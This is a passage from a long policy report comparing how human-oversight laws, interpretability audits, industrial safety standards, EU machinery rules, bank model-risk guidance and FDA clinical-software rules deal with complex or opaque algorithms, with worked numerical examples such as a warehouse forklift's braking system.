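Both main experiments are now dated, since they tested a price formula and X-ray heatmaps rather than language models that discuss a case with the operator. Work from 2025 and 2026 focuses more on which explanation suits which user. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which the public trusted explanations that matched how the model actually worked, while experts trusted those that agreed with what they already believed. If that holds generally, experts may be worst at spotting errors that match their own mistaken beliefs.

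### Policies that rely on a person to catch errors

Many governments allow algorithms in important decisions as long as a person stays involved. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts that take this approach. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement on individual decisions, not testing or audit.

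Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve every result without thinking. Fourteen stress that staff are free to disagree with the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which none of them defines precisely. It generally means that the person can overrule the system, understands it and does not depend on it.

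Green argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches. People accept bad advice and reject good advice. Metropolitan Police officers using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled risk scores that recommended release, and some were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Bainbridge had already warned that operators struggle to check a machine that outperforms them.

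The policies can also do harm by making a bad system seem safe. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The suppliers blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the suppliers more responsible, because they chose to use the system.

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong. Green cites experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as evidence that transparency makes people worse at correcting errors, but a simple design change removed that effect. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their algorithm's mistakes. In Michigan, fraud findings were wrong less often when staff had taken part. The evidence does support testing human checks rather than assuming they work, and Green's remedy requires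 no more than that.

Under this remedy, which Green calls institutional oversight, an agency must justify an important algorithm in writing before using it. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how reliable the algorithm is. If judgement matters a great deal and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If the decision follows fixed criteria and the algorithm is reliable, it can handle most of the decision-making. In mixed cases, people should decide unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would run these experiments first with members of the public and then with its own staff, and would keep monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, approves surveillance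 technology.

Officials can leave important facts out of a written justification, as those behind Robodebt did when they omitted averaging from their Cabinet proposal. Publication would have made that omission riskier, since welfare lawyers could have asked how the system calculated fortnightly income. The remedy would also be slow and expensive, so Green reserves it for high-stakes uses. Under this approach, the strictness of oversight depends first on the decision and on tested reliability. Opacity still matters, because Green would not treat an algorithm as trustworthy unless its code, training data and development were open to inspection.

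### What an auditor can verify

Green can doubt that transparency helps operators and still demand it for agencies, because auditors use it differently. In the flat-price experiments, seeing the formula's weights distracted participants who had to estimate a price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed cases that the formula would get badly wrong, and they had time to find them by reading the same weights. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box.

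Large networks are harder to inspect. Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work internally. They record activations, the numbers that pass between layers as a network handles an input, and look for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers label each feature by looking at the inputs that trigger it. The result is approximate and the labels are partly guesswork, so Rudin's objection to imitation models applies here too.

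Researchers can check a feature's label by intervening. If a feature seems to represent nationality, they can strengthen or suppress it and see whether the model's decisions change. If the decisions change, an auditor has good evidence that the feature affects them, which is more than a heatmap provides. Other methods estimate how much each training example contributed to the model's behaviour, and researchers have used them to find mislabelled data. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) also mentions that Anthropic examined internal activations during a safety audit of its model Claude in 2025.

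Showing that a feature is absent is much harder than showing that it is present. If an auditor searches a network for a nationality feature and finds none, the network may still represent nationality in a form the tool cannot detect, or infer it from a combination of name, address and language. The same applies to a search for hidden dangerous behaviour. A regulator can therefore treat a positive finding as a reason to investigate or refuse approval, but should not treat finding nothing as proof of safety.

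Orgad and colleagues, who want interpretability research to succeed, list further obstacles. Much of the research uses small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting the next word, and the results may not carry over to models that write pages of text. In one benchmark, ordinary prompting and further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. A finding that "layers 7 and 9 interact together" gives developers little to act on and policymakers even less. The field also has no agreed standard for success, so a regulator would have trouble deciding whether a company's submission was good enough.

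Most methods for seeing inside a model also require its weights, which the companies with the most powerful models usually keep secret. A law could give inspectors access to the weights, but some of the methods they need do not yet exist. Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish what a model is aiming at without interpretability. Even if they are right, current interpretability methods may not be able to establish it. For now, regulators have to rely mainly on tests of behaviour, with internal evidence as a supplement.

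### What a person needs to contest a decision

Someone refused food assistance needs to know the reason for the refusal, the facts behind it and how to correct them. Seeing the system's weights or activations would be of little use to them. A right to ask for human review helps less than it seems to because, as Green notes, it applies only after the harm and many people lack the knowledge or means to use it.

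Disclosing the inputs can be more useful than explaining the model. If clerks mistype 1% of the facts they enter, a score that uses 130 facts will rely on at least one error for about 73% of people (1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73), compared with about 3% for a score that uses three. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes decided whether a defendant got bail. A defendant can find such an error on a printed list of answers without understanding the formula, but would need the formula to tell whether the error mattered.

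Another option is to tell the person what would have changed the result, for example that they would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. This requires no access to the model's workings. Even a true explanation of this kind can be unhelpful, because many different changes might have reversed the result, and the person can't always make the smallest one. It also doesn't show whether the lender was entitled to count the debt. Ramachandram and colleagues find that many regulations call for transparency but few define a sufficient explanation.

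How much a person needs to know about the model depends on the kind of decision. A caseworker or tribunal can check pay stubs to see whether a household's income exceeds the limit, however the computer arrived at its suggestion. If the agency has to prove independently that the income is too high, the applicant can contest the refusal without seeing inside the model. A prediction that someone will be arrested within two years is different, because no document can show on the day of the hearing whether it is true. The score is then the evidence against the defendant, who can hardly challenge it without knowing how it was calculated and how often it is wrong.

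## Which safety regulators already demand more of complex or learning machines?

Safety engineers have to decide in advance how much proof a machine needs. A defendant can challenge a risk score at a hearing, but a hearing cannot undo an injury from a factory press. Safety rules usually start from the possible harm. Several add demands for machines whose behaviour engineers cannot fully test or predict, and these rules define complexity more precisely than most arguments about AI do.

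### Safety levels and simple parts

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical and programmable safety equipment. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes it as a basic standard for all kinds of industry. It covers safety functions, which are actions that bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. At SIL 1, a function that rarely has to act fails dangerously between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter.

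The level depends on the consequences of failure, and the calculation doesn't consider the technology used. Suppose a chemical vessel would burst once in 10 years without protection, and the company, given how many people work nearby, will accept one burst in 5,000 years. The safety function may then fail at most 10/5,000, or 0.2%, of the times it is needed, which is within SIL 2.

Complexity matters when the company chooses equipment. A part is type A, or simple, if engineers know every way its components can fail, can work out completely how it behaves after a fault, and have dependable failure data. If any of these is missing, the part is type B. A relay is usually type A, and anything with a microprocessor is usually type B.

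The usual method then limits the level that a part can claim, according to its safe failure fraction:

(safe failures + dangerous failures that automatic checks detect) / all failures

| Safe failure fraction | Type A, alone | Type B, alone | Type B, with one spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
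| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

Suppose the company is choosing between a simple pressure switch and a programmable sensor, and each has 1,000 failures per billion hours. Of these, 500 are safe, automatic checks catch another 300, and 200 are dangerous and stay hidden until the yearly inspection. The safe failure fraction is 80% for both. The chance that either has a hidden failure when the pressure rises averages about 200 × 10^-9 × 8,760 / 2, or 0.0009, well below the permitted 0.002. Yet the switch can do the job alone, while the programmable sensor qualifies only for SIL 1. To use the programmable sensor, the company would have to add a second sensor or improve the checks until the fraction reaches 90%.

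Two parts with the same job and the same calculated reliability therefore face different requirements. The justification is that the calculation is less trustworthy for the programmable sensor, because its engineers may have missed a way it can fail.

For design errors, IEC 61508 prescribes design and testing methods instead of a failure rate, because a program does not wear out and every copy contains the same mistakes. It recommends more of these methods, and more strongly, as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. It also advises against using AI to correct faults at any level above SIL 1.

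### Devices that engineers can test completely

DO-254, which the American aviation standards body RTCA published in 2000, covers electronic hardware in aircraft. It ranks hardware by how serious a failure would be, from level A, where it could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Separately, it classifies hardware as simple or complex. An item is simple only if tests and analysis together can show that it works correctly in all foreseeable conditions, without anomalous behaviour. If the manufacturer cannot show this, the item is classified as complex and treated more strictly.

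The manufacturer of a simple item must still verify it and keep track of its versions, but does not need extensive records of its design process. For a complex item, the manufacturer must plan and document the whole process, from the requirements to the final tests, because testing the finished product can't cover everything. At levels A and B, DO-254 calls for additional assurance, such as formal mathematical analysis or an architecture that contains the effects of a fault. A complex chip needs little of this work if its failure would be harmless. European and American authorities have since listed features that help classify a chip, including how many functions it has and how independent they are.

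The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used an even stricter definition of simplicity. A reactor protection system typically has four channels, so that the reactor still shuts down if one breaks. But if all four run the same program, one programming error could disable them together. Since 1993, NRC policy has been that applicants must analyse this danger in digital protection systems. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, they assume that the software error occurs at the same time. If the consequences would then be unacceptable, the plant needs a different way to perform the protective function, such as hard-wired controls.

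Staff guidance from 2016 let applicants leave out this analysis if the system had enough diversity, meaning that its channels worked in different ways, or if it was simple enough to test with every combination of inputs and every sequence of internal states. Few digital systems are that simple, because every extra input or stored value multiplies the number of cases. A small logic module that selects which of two commands controls a valve is more likely to qualify.

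The NRC has since given more weight to consequences. Its 2021 guidance scales the amount of analysis to the system's importance for safety, and in 2023 the commission allowed applicants to use risk estimates to justify other ways of dealing with the problem.

### Classes of AI and levels of use

These older rules often class both an ordinary program and a neural network as "complex". ISO/IEC TR 5469, from the two main international standards bodies, separates them. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and nobody can certify a product against it. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, mature safety standards don't deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

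TR 5469 sorts AI technology by how far engineers can show that it is safe. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference. Engineers know of no such methods for Class III technology.

A linear formula is Class I if engineers chose its weights and can justify them. A learned formula can also be Class I if engineers can analyse and verify its weights afterwards, so the label "AI" does not determine the class. Neural networks are more likely to be Class II or III because their weights are too complicated to check in this way. The ordinary code that runs the network may still be Class I, so one component can contain elements of different classes.

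The report combines these classes with six usage levels. Class I technology can follow existing standards at every level, so the table shows only the other two classes.

| Level | Role of the AI | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make decisions, as in fault diagnosis | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
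| B1 | Helps only to develop the system, but the resulting function can decide automatically | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B2 | Helps only to develop the system, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
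| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The table allows a system to keep learning in use only at level D. At every other level, it may learn only during development, because test results lose their value as the system's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. A later passage is softer and calls for very careful consideration before anyone uses an adaptive system at levels A to C.

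The usage levels measure how much the AI can affect safety. The SIL or a similar rating covers the possible harm separately, so a small packing machine and a chemical plant could both have AI at level A1. A manufacturer therefore has to consider how bad a failure would be, how much the AI could contribute to it, and how much anyone can prove about the AI.

### The scheme applied to a forklift

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a warehouse forklift with an AI system that should brake before a collision. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, but the system does not recognise a person and the forklift does not brake.

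A neural network that reads the camera and decides on its own when to brake is level A1. Existing standards cover the brake's wiring and the code that runs the network, but not the learned weights, so the network is Class II at best.

To show that it is Class II, the manufacturer would go through three stages: collecting data, training the network and producing outputs. For each stage, it would list the properties it wants, choose methods to check them and set acceptance criteria. The training pictures should include people who are kneeling, partly hidden or in dark clothing. Small changes to a picture should not make the network miss someone it would otherwise detect. In use, the truck should detect when the lighting is unlike anything in the training data.

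TR 5469 says the target failure rate and the required confidence should determine the amount of testing. If the truck may fail to detect at most 1 person in 1,000, about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure would establish this with 95% confidence, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. A thousand frames of one person walking past would not count as a thousand encounters. The result would apply only to similar warehouses, so the manufacturer has to watch for changes such as new uniforms or lamps.

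If the manufacturer cannot produce convincing evidence, the network is Class III and should not control the emergency brake. But the manufacturer could redesign the truck so that, for example, a laser scanner with fixed rules controls the emergency brake, while the network merely slows the truck when it detects someone in the distance. The network would then be at level C, where it affects how often the scanner has to act.

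Suppose people step into the truck's path 50 times a year and the scanner misses 1 in 10,000, or one person every 200 years. If the network slows the truck early enough to avoid 40 of these emergencies a year, the scanner misses someone once in 1,000 years. The manufacturer may treat the network as a bonus only if one miss in 200 years would be acceptable without it. The manufacturer must also rule out that the network causes more emergencies. If the network chose busier routes and raised the number of emergencies to 500 a year, there would be one miss every 20 years, even though the scanner was as good as before.

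At level D, the network might only count near misses for a weekly report and have no way to move or stop the truck. Its class would then make no difference, and it could even keep learning. The network and the possible injury are the same in all three designs, but the demands fall as the network has less influence over the brake.

### Safeguards for networks that engineers cannot verify

According to TR 5469, a design that tolerates errors is preferable to one that relies only on improving the AI. The report describes several error-tolerant designs.

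One approach adds a monitor and a simple back-up. When the monitor detects unusual inputs, outputs or internal activity, it switches to a conventional controller or cuts the power. Detecting problems is difficult because networks often give wrong answers with high confidence, and simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data. A heavy truck also needs time to stop, so the switch must happen while there is still enough distance.

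Another design uses conventional software to limit the network's outputs. The forklift's network could set any speed up to a maximum that a simple program calculates from the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the maximum is too low, the truck will always drive at that speed and the network will serve no purpose.

A manufacturer can also let several networks vote. If two networks each miss 1 person in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 person in 10,000. But if both fail on the same people, such as those in dark clothing, the second network adds nothing. Egawa and Mariani therefore suggest using different teams, training data and sensors. These measures make shared errors less likely but do not measure how many remain.

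Another option is a human supervisor, though TR 5469 warns that one may not reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road cannot see why the autonomous car is going so slowly, takes over, and creates the danger the car was avoiding. This resembles Bainbridge's problem of operators who must take over from a machine without the information it was using.

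The report sets lower expectations for explanations than many AI policies do, and calls it impractical to require a sufficient one for every Class II system. Heatmaps and similar tools can help engineers find errors, and recorded inputs and explanations are useful after an accident. But understanding a network's middle layers is not enough to show that it is safe, because other layers may change the result. Even decision trees, which people usually consider readable, can quickly become too complex to understand in real applications.

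A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. The project for the requirements part began in May 2024. Voting and comments on a committee draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A committee draft is an early version whose text can still change considerably.

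### The EU Machinery Regulation

Some of these distinctions will become binding law in Europe on 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive. It lets manufacturers assess most machines themselves. For some riskier products, such as chainsaws, they can do this only if they follow European standards or specifications that cover all the relevant safety requirements. For a shorter list of products, an independent body must examine the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit.

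The shorter list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", whether the manufacturer sells them separately or builds them into a machine. Ordinary devices for detecting people are on the longer list, which includes chainsaws. The maker of a conventional scanner that stops a robot arm can therefore avoid outside assessment by following the standards. A self-evolving camera system needs outside assessment even if it does the same job and is meant to prevent the same injury.

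The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) gives the reasons. The earlier list was based on a product's use or protective function. Lawmakers now thought that the way some machines are built could increase the risk whatever their use. They said that self-evolving systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity might make harm more likely and more severe.

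To add a product to the regulation's shorter list, the European Commission must first find a serious inherent risk, taking into account the severity of injuries, the number of people exposed and how easily they can avoid harm. It must then find at least one further problem: missing standards, repeated serious accidents, persistent misuse of the standards, or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. The list also includes vehicle lifts and guards for drive shafts, so complexity is not the only reason for outside assessment.

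The regulation does not define "self-evolving". In the ordinary sense, a network that is frozen, meaning it stops learning before sale, does not evolve. Intertek (2025), a testing company, interprets the term more broadly, to cover any system that learned its behaviour, even if only during training. Intertek would gain business from this interpretation, but there are good arguments for it. A frozen network is just as opaque and dependent on its data as one that is still learning. A narrow reading would also confine the rule mostly to adaptive safety systems, which engineers following TR 5469 would rarely use. But the European Union excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving", and a manufacturer could argue that this describes a frozen network. The interpretation could determine whether most learned safety components need outside assessment.

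Self-evolving control systems must also meet extra design requirements. They must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The machine must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Such a record could help explain why Ståhl and Romani's forklift failed to brake. However, the regulation requires this record only so that manufacturers can show compliance when a national authority asks. It does not give the driver or a workers' safety representative a right to see the record.

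Until 2026, machinery was also due to come under the detailed requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that their machines comply. The amendment did not change the list of products that need outside assessment. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

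Ståhl and Romani, officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, rightly point out that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They also call the period until August 2028 a limbo, but the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving systems will apply from January 2027, and the same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for products to August 2028 anyway. Their concern about the definition of a safety component may matter more in the long run. If lawmakers narrowed the definition to exclude AI-supported braking, such a braking system could fall outside the high-risk rules.

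### Do these rules discourage better machines?

The main objection to such rules is that they may delay a learning system that is safer than the simple device it would replace. Suppose a scanner misses 1 person in 1,000 and a camera network misses 1 in 5,000. If a company's warehouse trucks have 50,000 dangerous encounters a year, they would miss 50 people with the scanner and 10 with the network. Delaying the network by a year for outside assessment would therefore mean 40 more misses.

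This argument assumes that someone already knows the network's error rate. To show a rate of 1 in 5,000 with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need about 15,000 suitable encounters without a miss. Much of the assessment consists of producing and checking this evidence, so a manufacturer that skipped the assessment would not know whether the delay was causing deaths. The manufacturer could also introduce the network sooner by adding it to the scanner at level C instead of replacing the scanner.

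The objection is stronger where the rules cause delay without producing much evidence. American nuclear operators kept analogue protection systems for decades, partly because approval for digital ones was slow and uncertain. The Oconee plant in South Carolina began using the country's first fully digital reactor protection system only in 2011. It is hard to establish whether such delays make plants less safe, because nobody can observe how digital systems would have performed in those years. Fees can also keep out smaller firms. About 98% of companies in the European machinery sector are small or medium-sized, and the regulation requires assessment bodies to consider their needs when setting fees.

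Manufacturers can also game precise criteria. In the earlier pressure example, the programmable sensor had a safe failure fraction of 80%. If its maker added parts that caused 1,000 more safe failures per billion hours, the fraction would rise to 1,800/2,000, or 90%, and the sensor could qualify for SIL 2 on its own. It would still have the same 200 hidden dangerous failures per billion hours, and it would cause more needless shutdowns. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 stopped manufacturers from counting failures that have no effect on the safety function, but failures that cause a needless shutdown still count.

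A manufacturer might also split a complex controller into small devices that each pass as simple, but under DO-254 an item made entirely of simple parts can still count as complex. In Europe, manufacturers must assess how a machine's components interact, and self-evolving safety systems need outside assessment whether they are separate or built into the machine.

Splitting a design into modules can make it safer if the modules cannot affect each other. Two such modules with ten on-off inputs each need only 2,048 tests, compared with over a million if any combination of inputs might matter. But approving the parts separately is not enough, because the Mars Polar Lander was lost even though its legs and software each worked as intended. The EU rules leave a gap here because a machine does not need another outside assessment just for containing a self-evolving safety component that an outside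 body has already approved. If a manufacturer mounts an approved camera on a taller truck, where the load blocks its view, the manufacturer may be the only one to check whether the camera can still detect people.

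## How do banking, medicine and public administration weigh complexity and opacity?

Banks, hospitals and benefits offices seldom have a numerical limit on how often their software may fail, like the one an engineer can set for a forklift's brake, so their regulators rely more on judgement. American bank regulators leave each bank to weigh a model's complexity against its importance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses opacity to help decide whether a program needs its approval. Canada's government assigns points for complexity and impact and adds them up.

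### How American banks rate their models

Banks use statistical models to set interest rates, detect fraud and estimate how much they could lose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on these models. It treated models as riskier if they were more complex, had more uncertain inputs, were used more widely or had a greater potential impact. It also called for a review of every model at least once a year. The law firm Davis Polk reports that many people found the guidance too prescriptive yet unclear in important places.

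On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under SR 26-2, a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity and with the number and importance of its assumptions, and poor data also increase it. The model's exposure and purpose together determine its materiality. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, measured for instance by the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help to meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier.

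Suppose a bank uses a short regression to forecast losses on $40 billion of mortgages, and regulators rely on the forecast when they set the bank's capital. The bank also uses a neural network to choose which customers receive an email about savings accounts. The network has the higher inherent risk, but the regression gets more rigorous oversight because it is far more material. The bank may class the network as immaterial. If it does, it need only keep the network on a list, monitor its performance and watch for any change that would make it material.

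Complexity makes more difference when two models do the same job. If the bank replaced the mortgage regression with a neural network, materiality would stay the same, but the bank should test the network more thoroughly because testing is supposed to be in proportion to both complexity and materiality. SR 26-2 does not specify how much more, so two banks could read it carefully and test the same network quite differently. IEC 61508, by contrast, gives engineers a table that shows exactly what a programmable sensor must do to match a simple switch.

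A model can pass review without being readable. Where checking the theory behind a model is impractical, the bank can use interpretability tools or compare the results with those of other models. It should also compare forecasts with actual outcomes. This is closer to London's position on medicines, that testing can substitute for understanding, than to Rudin's preference for readable models. The bank is still expected to make these checks when a supplier keeps its model secret, although it may never see the code. The agencies also want banks to consider how models depend on one another, since two otherwise sound models will both be wrong if they rely on the same bad house-price forecast.

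### Why the guidance leaves out both ends of the range

SR 26-2 defines a model as a "complex quantitative method" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software that applies no such theory. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. If a bank used the four systems from the food assistance example to decide on loans, the guidance would cover the regression and the neural network but not the table of rules or the language-model agent.

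The stated reason for leaving out generative and agentic AI is that it is "novel and rapidly evolving". In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, adds that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technology may need a different approach (Bowman, 2026). Her argument has some merit, since a yearly validation makes little sense for a language model whose supplier changes it every month. But banks probably need more help with these systems because they are new, and leaving them out reduces the help available for now.

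The agencies give no reason for excluding rule-based software beyond their definition of a model. They may have thought ordinary software controls were enough. A guide to statistical validation would be of little use for checking a table of fees. But rule-based software can still do serious harm. Wells Fargo disclosed in 2018 that a tool it used to decide which struggling borrowers qualified for easier mortgage terms had miscalculated attorneys' fees. The bank had wrongly refused or failed to offer new terms to about 870 customers, and 545 of them lost their homes. The tool as a whole might count as a model, but the error was in arithmetic.

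The same footnote says that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance excludes. Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) qualifies this by saying that departure "alone" will not lead to criticism. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank that depends heavily on complex models may need it too.

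### What the agencies have done since April

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change, promised a public request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still only planned in June, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by then examiners had started asking about AI during routine examinations, to collect information rather than give instructions.

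In the spring the OCC had reported that banks might expand their use of generative and agentic AI in material financial decisions. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes its warning about a "lack of explainability" and about validation methods that the industry was still developing. The OCC had therefore identified opacity as a problem in the same systems that the joint guidance left out.

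State officials moved faster in some respects. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI. That month, state attorneys general urged Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

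On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework intended mainly for generative and agentic systems. It calls them "super intelligence", which is a recent executive order's replacement for the term "artificial intelligence" and does not mean that the systems exceed human ability. Examiners may classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given it, and how closely people supervise it, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

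The OCC's framework is the clearest official statement of consequence-based oversight in American banking, and it covers some of the simple software that SR 26-2 leaves out. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability and reversibility among the factors a bank could consider when it rates a use. It also gives complexity and opacity as reasons a bank may struggle to explain an outcome or notice that it has broken a rule. The framework applies only to OCC examiners and sets no requirements for banks.

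The Federal Reserve's public position is similar. In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (Bowman, 2026), the vice chair told an international audience that actual use and materiality should inform how intense controls are, and that lower-risk uses should get lighter controls.

### Canada and Singapore draw wider boundaries

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), made the opposite choice about scope. The earlier version of its guideline E-23 covered only models that produce quantitative estimates. The law firm DWW says the new version, released on 11 September 2025, covers any model that "processes input data to generate results" and expressly includes AI. The guideline therefore now covers a language model that summarises a loan application, even though it produces no quantitative estimate.

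Banks and insurers complained that the definition in OSFI's *Guideline E-23* was too broad. OSFI replied that it had kept the definition broad on purpose, and that institutions should manage each model according to its risk rating. *Guideline E-23* counts complexity towards risk because complex techniques "heighten different aspects" of it. A broad definition with light duties for low-rated models avoids the American gap, but institutions have to find and rate many more programs. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027.

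Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its AI risk-management guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every AI technology, and institutions should apply them in proportion to risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The draft that MAS published for comment in November 2025 proposed to rate each use of AI by its impact, the AI's complexity and how far the institution relies on the AI. Reliance is a useful addition because a model that recommends a loan to an officer who reads the file is less dangerous than the same model deciding alone on a loan of the same size.

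The guidelines cover generative AI and agents from the start. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 2027 as the date for the parts on management and oversight, and October 2028 for the controls on building and running a system. However, MAS has not settled the requirements for agents and plans to consult on further guidance in 2027, Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Ordinary rule-based programs may not be covered, since the guidelines are about AI.

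The revised E-23 and the MAS guidelines are too new to have changed any outcomes. SR 11-7 was in force for fifteen years, but no study seems to have compared losses at banks that followed it closely with losses at banks that did not. Individual cases can only show where such guidance fails. In January 2012, after a review of the kind SR 11-7 called for, JPMorgan's own reviewers approved a complex new model of how much its investment office might lose on a bad day. The bank's later inquiry found that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 2% to 4%, the correct result was 2/3, or 67%, but the spreadsheet gave 2/6, or 33%. The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were. The reviewers had approved the model with this error in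 it, though anyone who checked the cell could have found it. The office lost more than $6 billion that year, mainly because of the trades it chose, but the model had made those trades look safer.

### When medical advice becomes a device

Bank regulators already supervise the bank, whatever software it uses. The FDA has to decide first whether a program is a medical device, because it has no power over the program otherwise. In 2016 Congress took some software for clinicians out of the definition of a device. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

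- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software.

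The last condition is a test of opacity. A program that suggests a cholesterol drug can stay outside the FDA's control if it shows the doctor the patient's readings, the guideline it applied and how the two led to the suggestion. A program that gives the same suggestion without a basis the doctor can review is a device and may need the FDA's permission before sale. A wrong suggestion would harm the patient equally in both cases, but the first program gives the doctor a chance to catch it.

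Opacity determines whether the FDA regulates many of these programs as devices, but the strictness of its controls depends mainly on the risk to patients. Its three classes range from low-risk products that seldom need review before sale to products that could kill if they fail. Under the first condition, software that reads an X-ray is a device even if it explains its results clearly.

The requirement that clinicians be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation is less strict than it may seem. The FDA's guidance suggests giving the clinician a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it, the results of any clinical studies and any missing information about the patient. A clinician can read all of that and still be unable to trace a neural network's calculations. The requirement also assumes that clinicians will review the basis when they can. In Jabbour's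 experiment, heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased models. This is a reason to doubt the assumption, though a heatmap is a poorer basis for review than a guideline and a list of readings.

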